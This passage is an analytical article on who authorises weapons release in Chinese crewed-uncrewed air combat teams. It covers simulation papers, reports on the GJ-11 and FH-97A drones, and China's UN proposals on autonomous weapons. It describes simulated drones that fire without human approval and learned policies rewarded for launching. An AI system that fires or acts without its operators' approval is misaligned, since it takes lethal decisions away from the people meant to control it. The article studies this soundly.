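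About 70 percent of the networks' defeats came from running out of missiles, which the rules count as a loss. One might expect this from a policy that earns points for launching, although the researchers don't test that explanation. A pilot who turned down poor shots might have won some of those fights.

### A shot that nobody chooses

Liu and colleagues, who said there was little research on drones under limited supervision, give the crewed aircraft a larger role. Their drones follow paths planned by an ant colony algorithm, with help from a standard route-finding method called A*, rather than learning how to act. Each drone then turns left or right or flies straight. The researchers favor the ant colony algorithm partly because its randomness makes the drones harder to predict.

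The crewed aircraft stays behind the fight, jams the enemy's radars and assigns the targets. An autopilot does most of its flying so that the pilot can watch the battle and adjust the drones' tactics. For each pair of drone and enemy, the model calculates an advantage and a threat from their distance and angle. The crewed aircraft can have each drone attack the enemy it has the greatest advantage over or the one that threatens it most. In the simulation, this only requires picking the largest or smallest of each drone's values, so the pilot's nominal authority over target assignment involves no human judgement.

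Firing isn't a decision at all. When a drone has an enemy within its radar's 60-degree cone and 60-kilometre range, it destroys that enemy with probability

$$p=\delta e^{-bd}+w$$

where *d* is the distance, and *b* and *w* are constants whose values the researchers don't list. The coefficient δ is 1 if only the attacker has the other aircraft in its radar and 0.5 if each has the other. Jamming by the crewed aircraft reduces it to 0.1, presumably for the enemy's shots, although the formula is written for the friendly side.

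In this model, aiming at a target is the same as shooting at it. A real fighter can track an aircraft for minutes without launching a weapon, but here every moment of tracking might destroy the target, so a drone can't keep an enemy on radar while the pilot decides. The model would have to be changed to allow the permission level from the 2008 simulation in which a drone prepares an attack and waits.

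Liu and colleagues ran 20 fights of four drones against four without the crewed aircraft, and the two sides won about equally often. They then added the crewed aircraft to one side, ran 20 more, and found a marked improvement, which they show only as a curve. They attribute the improvement to both the jamming and the pilot's help with decisions. But jamming alone cuts δ by at least four fifths, which could easily account for the whole gain. To isolate the effect of supervision, they needed to test a jammer that assigned no targets, or a supervisor that didn't jam. Giving only one side a jammer creates much the same problem that they criticize in an earlier learned policy's test of four drones against two, where superior numbers made it hard to judge the quality of the decisions.

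### Rules a reviewer can read

*Fully Interpretable SECA Rule-Driven Manned-Unmanned Teaming Confrontation Strategy*, by Ding, Ru, Lv and Mo (2026), is one of the newest proposals and is intended to work without opaque networks. Chen and colleagues cite it in their 2026 architecture for manned-unmanned air combat. SECA stands for State-Event-Condition-Action, as Wang and colleagues explain in a paper on a related system, T-SECA. Each rule applies in a particular state and specifies the action to take when an event occurs and a condition is met.

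An invented rule for weapons release shows why the format is attractive:

- **State:** approaching the target
- **Event:** the target comes within missile range
- **Condition:** the pilot has approved this target in the last 20 seconds
- **Action:** fire

If a designer deletes the condition, the drone fires automatically, much as in Liu's model, but anyone reviewing the rules can see that the condition is missing. T-SECA has only 25 rules, so a reviewer could take an afternoon to read every rule that ends in a launch. The Shenyang networks contain no written condition that a reviewer could check for.

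Being able to read a drone's rules doesn't give anyone the authority to overrule them. Ding and colleagues promise "deep human-machine collaboration" in their subtitle, a phrase that might mean the pilot approves shots, writes the rules beforehand or only understands what the drone is doing.

Wang and colleagues report that T-SECA won more than 60 percent of its simulated fights against two other rule-based systems, and still won about 60 percent under severe jamming. That is a good result for a program that fights alone. For a wingman that needs approval to fire, winning while its radar is jammed would mean it is coping well, but winning while its link to the pilot is jammed would call for a check on whether it fired without approval.

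### A separate output for the missile

Learned policies can also separate the decision to fire from the choice of manoeuvres. Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Supervision-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Action in BVR Engagement*, study combat beyond visual range (BVR) and don't describe a crewed partner. They say earlier methods either learn when to fire from rare rewards or follow a preset firing rule. Their network has two "heads", one that chooses manoeuvres and another that learns from past launches to predict whether a missile would hit.

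They train the second head with a standard penalty for bad predictions,

$$-\big[y\ln q+(1-y)\ln(1-q)\big]$$

where *q* is the predicted chance of a hit and *y* is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. A prediction of 80 percent costs 0.22 if the missile hits and 1.61 if it misses, so overconfidence is expensive.

This looks like the easiest of the learned designs to combine with a pilot's approval. The drone could keep manoeuvring, show the pilot the estimated chance of a hit, such as 80 percent, and wait. The danger is that the pilot could read too much into the number. The pilot still has to judge whether the shot is right, because the head learns only from hits and misses, so a missile that hit an airliner would count as a success.

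### Wingmen without an input for orders

Other papers describe drones that fight alongside a crewed leader but leave unclear who fires. In *Autonomous Maneuver Strategy of UAV Wingman Air Combat*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2024) train several low-level policies for fighting the enemy and cooperating with the leader, and a high-level policy that chooses among them. The rewards depend on the drone's situation relative to both the leader and the enemy. In simulation, the drone could help the leader strike an enemy, but it may have done so either by shooting or by driving the enemy towards the leader's missiles. A pilot could choose among the low-level policies in place of the high-level policy, but choosing "attack" might start a policy that includes firing.

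Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Research on intelligent decision-making methods for coordinated attack*, train attack policies for a "loyal wingman" team. They start with easier tasks, carry over what the policies learn to later ones, and test the policies in a simulation with a detailed flight model. They report efficient attacks and good survival, and think the work could guide real operations.

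Of the 50 variables in their table of inputs, 48 describe the positions, distances, angles, speeds and movements of three friendly aircraft and one enemy. The table lists the other two only as *o*₁ and *o*₂. Unless one of those carries an instruction, the policy can't detect that the pilot wants it to hold fire, so it can't learn to obey. None of the Shenyang networks' 331 inputs is an order or an approval, so they can't learn to obey one.

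The same group has also worked on explanations. In *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle collaborative interpretable method for intelligent air combat*, Xiong and colleagues (2025) want to help pilots understand why a drone acts as it does. They distinguish ten manoeuvres, from level flight to barrel rolls, by changes in speed, direction and height, and use Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among the inputs that produced it. Suppose that a drone's score for turning towards an enemy is 0.3 if it knows only the distance, 0.1 if it knows only the angle, 0.8 if it knows both and 0 if it knows neither. Averaging over the two orders in which it could learn them gives

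$$\text{distance}=\tfrac12(0.3+0.7)=0.5,\qquad \text{angle}=\tfrac12(0.1+0.5)=0.3$$

The pilot could then see that distance mattered more. Researchers at Southeast University have a similar aim in *Interpreting Decision-Making Behavior in AI-Piloted Aircraft in Aerial Combat Scenarios* (2025), and hope that interpreting an AI pilot's decisions will increase people's trust in it. But if the drone can fire by itself, the pilot may see an explanation only after the drone has launched a missile.

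*An intelligent modeling method for aircraft formation behaviors integrating LLM technology* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to save engineers work in building simulations. The system turns a description of a tactic into a formal set of states, then matches each state to a stored behaviour. Whoever builds the simulation supplies the description before the fight. If a pilot used the same technique to pass intentions to a drone from the cockpit, it would have to cope with orders like "take care of the one on the left", where a wrong match could turn an order to follow an aircraft into an order to shoot it down.

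### What a missing approval step means

In both of the simulations with a fully described firing rule, the Shenyang networks and Liu's model, a drone shoots without anyone's approval. This doesn't show that the researchers want real drones to do so, because they were studying manoeuvres and tactics and simplified other parts of flying and combat. The Shenyang researchers also leave out takeoff and landing and replace the pilot of the crewed aircraft with a network. Liu and colleagues leave out climbing and diving, and they write that drones still need human decisions, above all in air combat.

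Pilot approval could be modeled, though. Huo and Duan included the transfer of formation control between pilot and swarm in their game, and the same could be done for permission to fire. Leaving approval out can also affect later work, because engineers who develop one of these policies further start with a drone that has never had to wait for a pilot's answer, and later versions have to match its win rate.

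### What waiting costs

Adding pilot approval later would probably make such a policy worse. The Shenyang networks choose an action every second. If the pilot takes 12 seconds to answer, the approval arrives 12 decisions late, and the target may have turned away by then. The networks have no input showing that a request is pending, so they might repeat the request every second until the pilot answers.

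Neither team tests such a delay, but an invented duel shows how much it could matter. Two drones have each other in range, and each has a 10 percent chance of destroying the other every three seconds. One of them has to wait for approval before it can fire. Ignoring ties:

| Time to get approval | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| 6 seconds | 81% | 41% |
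| 12 seconds | 66% | 33% |
| 30 seconds | 35% | 17% |

A developer who saw these figures would be tempted to replace permission with a veto or to drop the approval step altogether. This seems to me the most serious problem with leaving approval out, because even people who intended to put it back would be tempted.

The duel assumes that the drone requests approval only when it is ready to shoot, but it could do so earlier. In Liu's simulation, the two sides start about 100 kilometres apart and their radars reach 60 kilometres. Even flying straight at each other at top speed, they need 74 seconds to come within radar range. In that time a pilot could approve four targets, at about 18 seconds each, without delaying the drones, though old approvals would still have to expire.

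A fairer test would therefore include the delay in training. It would add pending requests and approvals to the policy's inputs, block the launch output until an approval arrived, and let the drone learn when to ask. Without a penalty for requests, the best strategy would be to ask for permission to shoot at everything as early as possible, and the pilot would face 20 requests from four drones before the fight had begun. A small penalty for each request would discourage this, but if it were too large, the drones would stop asking and never fire.

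## What is known about authority in China's actual drone teams

The drones in the Shenyang networks and in Liu's model shoot without anyone's approval, but a person apparently pressed a button in the live-fire attack that Chinese state television described in November 2026.

The aircraft was the GJ-11, a tailless stealth drone with internal weapons bays. It is a good aircraft to check the papers against because the air force has it in service, an official film shows it flying beside crewed fighters, and one of its operators has described firing a weapon from it.

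### The first live shot

CCTV News (央视新闻), the state broadcaster's news service, reported the attack on 9 November in *攻击-11首次实弹攻击，首发命中！细节揭秘* (2026). Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting, two of the air force's first female drone operators, and their colleagues hit the target with the first weapon they fired. Shi recalled that some cloud was in the way and that the drone had seemed likely to land with its weapon unused. After another circuit, the crew found the target and fired.

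CCTV News published a longer report the next day, in which Shi's account mentions pressing the launch button. The Chinese sentence has no subject, so Shi, Fu or another crew member may have pressed it. The earlier version says only "successfully launched", so an editor may have added the mention of the button.

| Step of the attack | What CCTV reported | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The crew found the target on another circuit | Whether a person or software spotted it first |
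| Identification | Nothing | Who or what confirmed that it was the right object |
| Target assignment | Nothing | Who chose the target, and when |
| Weapons release | Someone pressed the launch button | Who authorised the shot |
| Guidance | The weapon hit | How it steered |

The crew was looking for a particular target, so somebody had probably chosen it before the flight. That would be normal for a first live-fire test, and it is weak evidence of how crews would be given targets in a war.

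If the longer version is accurate, a person had to act before the weapon left the aircraft, so the drone didn't fire because a request went unanswered. That rules out the veto and autonomous levels but fits both manual and permission, since the drone's software might have worked out the attack and waited for approval. The use of a launch button doesn't establish how much control the person had. In many bombing systems, the button gives the crew's consent and a computer picks the moment of release. The person pressing it may also have been carrying out a commander's order.

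According to CCTV, the operators control the whole flight by sending commands from a cabin on the ground, which the air force can move close to the front. Sessions usually last more than six hours. The job requires several specialisms, including flying, managing the payload and monitoring the data link. This arrangement is very different from having one fighter pilot supervise four drones in spare moments.

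Someone in the crew therefore probably watches for link loss. But CCTV doesn't explain what the GJ-11 does with its weapons if the link fails, and "sending commands" could mean anything from ordering a turn to ordering a search of a valley. The report also doesn't mention a crewed aircraft taking part in the strike, so the best-described strike is direct evidence about a ground crew and its drone, but only indirect evidence about a pilot and an unmanned wingman.

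### In formation with the J-20 and J-16D

The pictures of teamwork come from a different film, a short one released by the air force in November 2025, in which the GJ-11 flew with a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D, the electronic-warfare version of the J-16. According to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026), the film revealed that the drone had entered service, and CCTV said it marked the air force's official entry into manned-unmanned operations.

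The November 2026 footage mostly shows the aircraft up close. 中华网's *空军展示攻击-11隐身无人机 细节曝光引发关注* (2026) describes a 26-second clip of the wings, fuselage and landing gear, with the drone leaving its hangar, taking off and flying. Satam's *Our Best Look Yet at China's GJ-11 UCAV* (2026) also traces the formation flight to the previous year's film.

The Chinese reports describe a live-fire strike and a formation flight, but they don't connect them. *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026) mentions the strike and the teaming with J-16 and J-20 fighters in a single sentence, which could lead a reader to think a J-20 pilot ordered the shot.

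A formation flight reveals very little about authority, because the three aircraft would look the same on film if the J-20's crew directed the drone, if operators in a ground cabin flew it, or if it followed a route loaded before take-off. CCTV's statement that operators control the entire flight from the cabin favours the second possibility, though it may apply only to training.

CCTV comes closest to describing armed teamwork when it lists what drones can do in combat. It says they can scout ahead of crewed aircraft, act as decoys, or serve as an arsenal that launches guided weapons "under the guidance of" a crewed aircraft. The last role resembles PLA Daily's intermediate form, in which a pilot may control the weapons of a drone that a rear station flies. But CCTV gives no example, and "guidance" might mean either an order to fire or target coordinates that the pilot sends to a ground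 crew, who then decide whether to fire.

Commentators have claimed more than the footage shows. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military affairs expert, told the Global Times that the three aircraft were a perfect combination for breaking through enemy defences. He supposed that the GJ-11 had been tested extensively before the joint flight, and concluded that it had "likely" achieved combat capability. These are reasonable guesses about an aircraft already in service, but they don't show who may fire. CCTV used the future tense, saying that the drone "will become" the most effective loyal wingman.

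### New aircraft at Zhuhai

A manufacturer's claim from the Zhuhai air show in December 2026 bears more directly on authority. Feihong, part of the state-owned space company CASC, showed a full-size FH-97A, a combat drone that had appeared four years earlier as a display model. Photographs now show it taking off from a runway. Newdick (2026) reports in *China’s FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft* that Feihong says the drone can run its own target-detection and engagement sequence once a human operator has authorised the action.

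This sounds like the permission level, and for some missions it may be, but that depends on whether the operator authorises the action before or after the drone detects a target. An operator who authorises it beforehand has approved a hunt without seeing what the drone will find. If the drone first presents a target and the operator then approves the attack, the human has decided to fire and the drone carries out the decision. The X-45A test of 2005 followed this second order, with a pilot consenting to an attack on a site that was already known. Feihong's description, at least as Newdick reports it, fits either order. It also omits how long an authorisation lasts and whether it covers one target or, say, every radar in a valley.

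AVIC showed models of a light fighter with crewed and uncrewed versions. *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations* (Fan and Liang, 2026) gives it a top speed of Mach 1.5 and an internal payload of about 600 kilograms, including weapons. The two versions would share a production line. Fu Qianshao, a military affairs expert, told Fan and Liang that a typical use would be for one crewed fighter to command several uncrewed ones.

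Fu's scenario is a forecast about a concept, so it can't establish how AVIC would divide decisions. One expert argument in the article is that pilots would already understand the performance and limits of the aircraft they were directing, because they would be flying a closely related one. This bears on the division of decisions because it should help with predictability, as the term is used in coactive design. A pilot would have a good idea of how tightly the drone can turn and how far it can fly, but this familiarity wouldn't help the pilot predict which objects its software will identify as missile launchers.

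### A second person in the cockpit

A column from 环时枢密院十号, an account linked to the Global Times, used the show to argue that drones will have only limited autonomy for a long time and will mostly need to work with crewed aircraft. It concludes that the back-seat pilot of a two-seat fighter, such as the J-20S or the J-16, should therefore operate the drones.

The columnist contrasts this with American plans. F-22 pilots, who fly alone, are due to be the first to control the US Air Force's new wingmen from the air, and pilots of the single-seat F-35 and F-47 should follow. Planners first expected two drones per fighter and later discussed as many as eight. Luke Cropsey, a US Air Force lieutenant general, has now acknowledged that there is more data than operators can handle in real time. The US plans to have AI filter the information, which the columnist sees as relying on software that may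 not be good enough.

The column is partly a boast about Chinese pragmatism, and it presents no trial in which two-person crews did better. Its reasoning is limited but sound. Attention is the scarce resource in nearly all of the models, and a second person adds more. With somebody free to answer requests, a designer has less reason to set weapons to veto to save time.

The German helicopter trials suggest some caution, because a commander who had a pilot to do the flying still forgot to send a drone ahead. A second seat also raises the question of whether the drone operator may approve a shot alone or needs the agreement of the pilot in front. The column doesn't address this question, which would matter most when the pilot is dodging a missile and can't discuss the shot.

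If the columnist is right about limited autonomy, the learned policies that handle whole battles without a person are a poor guide to the wingmen of the next few years, and the older schemes, in which a person makes some decisions and delegates others, would be a better one.

### From the papers to the aircraft

The official reports on the GJ-11 and the coverage of the FH-97A and AVIC's dual-mode fighter don't name any engineering model. They don't mention limited intervention, authorization levels, fuzzy cognitive maps or a workload trigger, and they don't attribute the onboard software to any of the research groups.

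Some connections between institutions exist. Shi and Fu graduated from the National University of Defense Technology, where Niu Yifeng and Shen Lincheng work, and Shi's earlier field was image processing. AVIC, whose institutes published the spin-recovery experiment and the Shenyang networks, is also displaying the dual-mode fighter. Neither fact is evidence that a particular algorithm went into a particular aircraft, because a university can train an operator without supplying the drone's software, and a large company can publish research that its designers never use.

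The public details fit the older, simpler designs better than the newer ones. A ground crew controls the flight and someone presses a button, much as in the manual setting that Luan and colleagues preferred for weapons in 2008. This may reflect caution about weapons, the limits of the software, or only what the air force is willing to show on television.

### What China proposes at the United Nations

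China has been more explicit about human control in diplomacy. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides these weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable system has five features:

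1. **Lethality:** it carries enough of a payload to kill.
2. **Autonomy:** humans don't intervene or exercise control at any time while it carries out its task.
3. **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution:** it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

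The list was not new. Lawfare found much the same features in a Chinese position paper of April 2018.

The 2022 paper also describes a "killing chain" of observation, orientation, decision and action, the same steps as Boyd's loop. It argues that autonomy at some links doesn't necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, and that a highly autonomous reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern if its autonomy plays no part in killing. This resembles how the engineers grade each function separately, but unlike Luan and colleagues, the diplomats don't give the decision to fire its own level.

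China's position has changed little since. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako finds the five features unchanged in China's contributions through the expert sessions of 2025, and he saw no shift as of early 2026. In October 2025, China told the UN General Assembly's First Committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". In November, it abstained on a resolution calling for urgent progress; 156 states supported the resolution, and the United States and Russia opposed it. That month China also submitted another working paper (China, 2025), which calls the CCW the most appropriate forum but doesn't mention the five features or human control.

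The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising the Guardian's report, says that more than 100 states wanted new law. But all 128 parties had to agree. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the draft at about two in the morning on the last night still had states "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold blames Russia and the United States and doesn't mention China.

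### A drone that fires when nobody answers

Suppose that a drone has its weapons at the veto level, with a time limit of ten seconds. Its operator can recall it at any point before launch, it attacks only radars, and its software doesn't change in flight. China's five features then apply as follows:

| Feature | While the link works | While the link is jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes |
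| No human control throughout the task | No, the operator can object | Arguable, since a human set the task but can't intervene now |
| Impossible to terminate | No | Arguable, unless the drone stops by itself |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No |
| Evolution | No | No |

The permissive reading rests on China's proposal to ban systems with "all of the five characteristics". This drone has one of them when the link works and at most three when it doesn't, so the ban would never apply. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, likewise describes the features as a package in its *CCW Report*, and Mako thinks the approach leaves room for systems that a human supervises without approving every attack. The ban is narrow, because lethal weapons can combine the other four features in 16 ways and China would prohibit only one. Few armed forces would want that one anyway, since a weapon that nobody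 can stop and that attacks regardless of target would endanger its owner.

The restrictive reading starts from the paper's next paragraph, which says that acceptable systems are "always under human control" and that humans can suspend them "at any time". A drone that fires while its link is jammed fails both conditions, because nobody can control or suspend it. The paper sorts autonomous weapons into only two categories, so a system that isn't acceptable ought to be unacceptable. Its list of unacceptable features is also open-ended ("include but not limited to"), so a weapon could be unacceptable without having all of them. In The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*, a Chinese official named Jiang also calls for AI weapons to operate under human control at all times.

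The permissive reading is stronger on what China would ban, because "all of the five" is hard to read any other way, but the restrictive reading is stronger on what China could call acceptable. A weapon can fall between the two definitions, such as a drone that treats jamming as consent. That drone is harder to classify when the link is working, because the answer depends on whether a ten-second chance to object counts as control when the operator is too busy to use it.

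The term "recall" also needs careful interpretation, because recalling a drone does not stop a missile it has already fired. The crew would also need a way to divert or destroy the missile. An operator who looks up after eleven seconds can still recall the aircraft, but by then it has already fired.

The FH-97A raises the same problem if its operator authorises it to hunt for targets instead of approving a particular one. The ban would not cover it, because a human started the task and its software can presumably distinguish between kinds of target. To meet the standard for acceptable systems, it would need a way for the operator to suspend the hunt at any moment, and a rule that stopped it from attacking when the operator could no longer do so.

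China's paper is a proposal for a treaty and doesn't set rules for the air force's software. China has a separate duty to review new weapons under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, but according to Mako it discloses very little about those reviews. A review of the GJ-11 could have settled what the drone does when a request goes unanswered without anyone outside the armed forces knowing.
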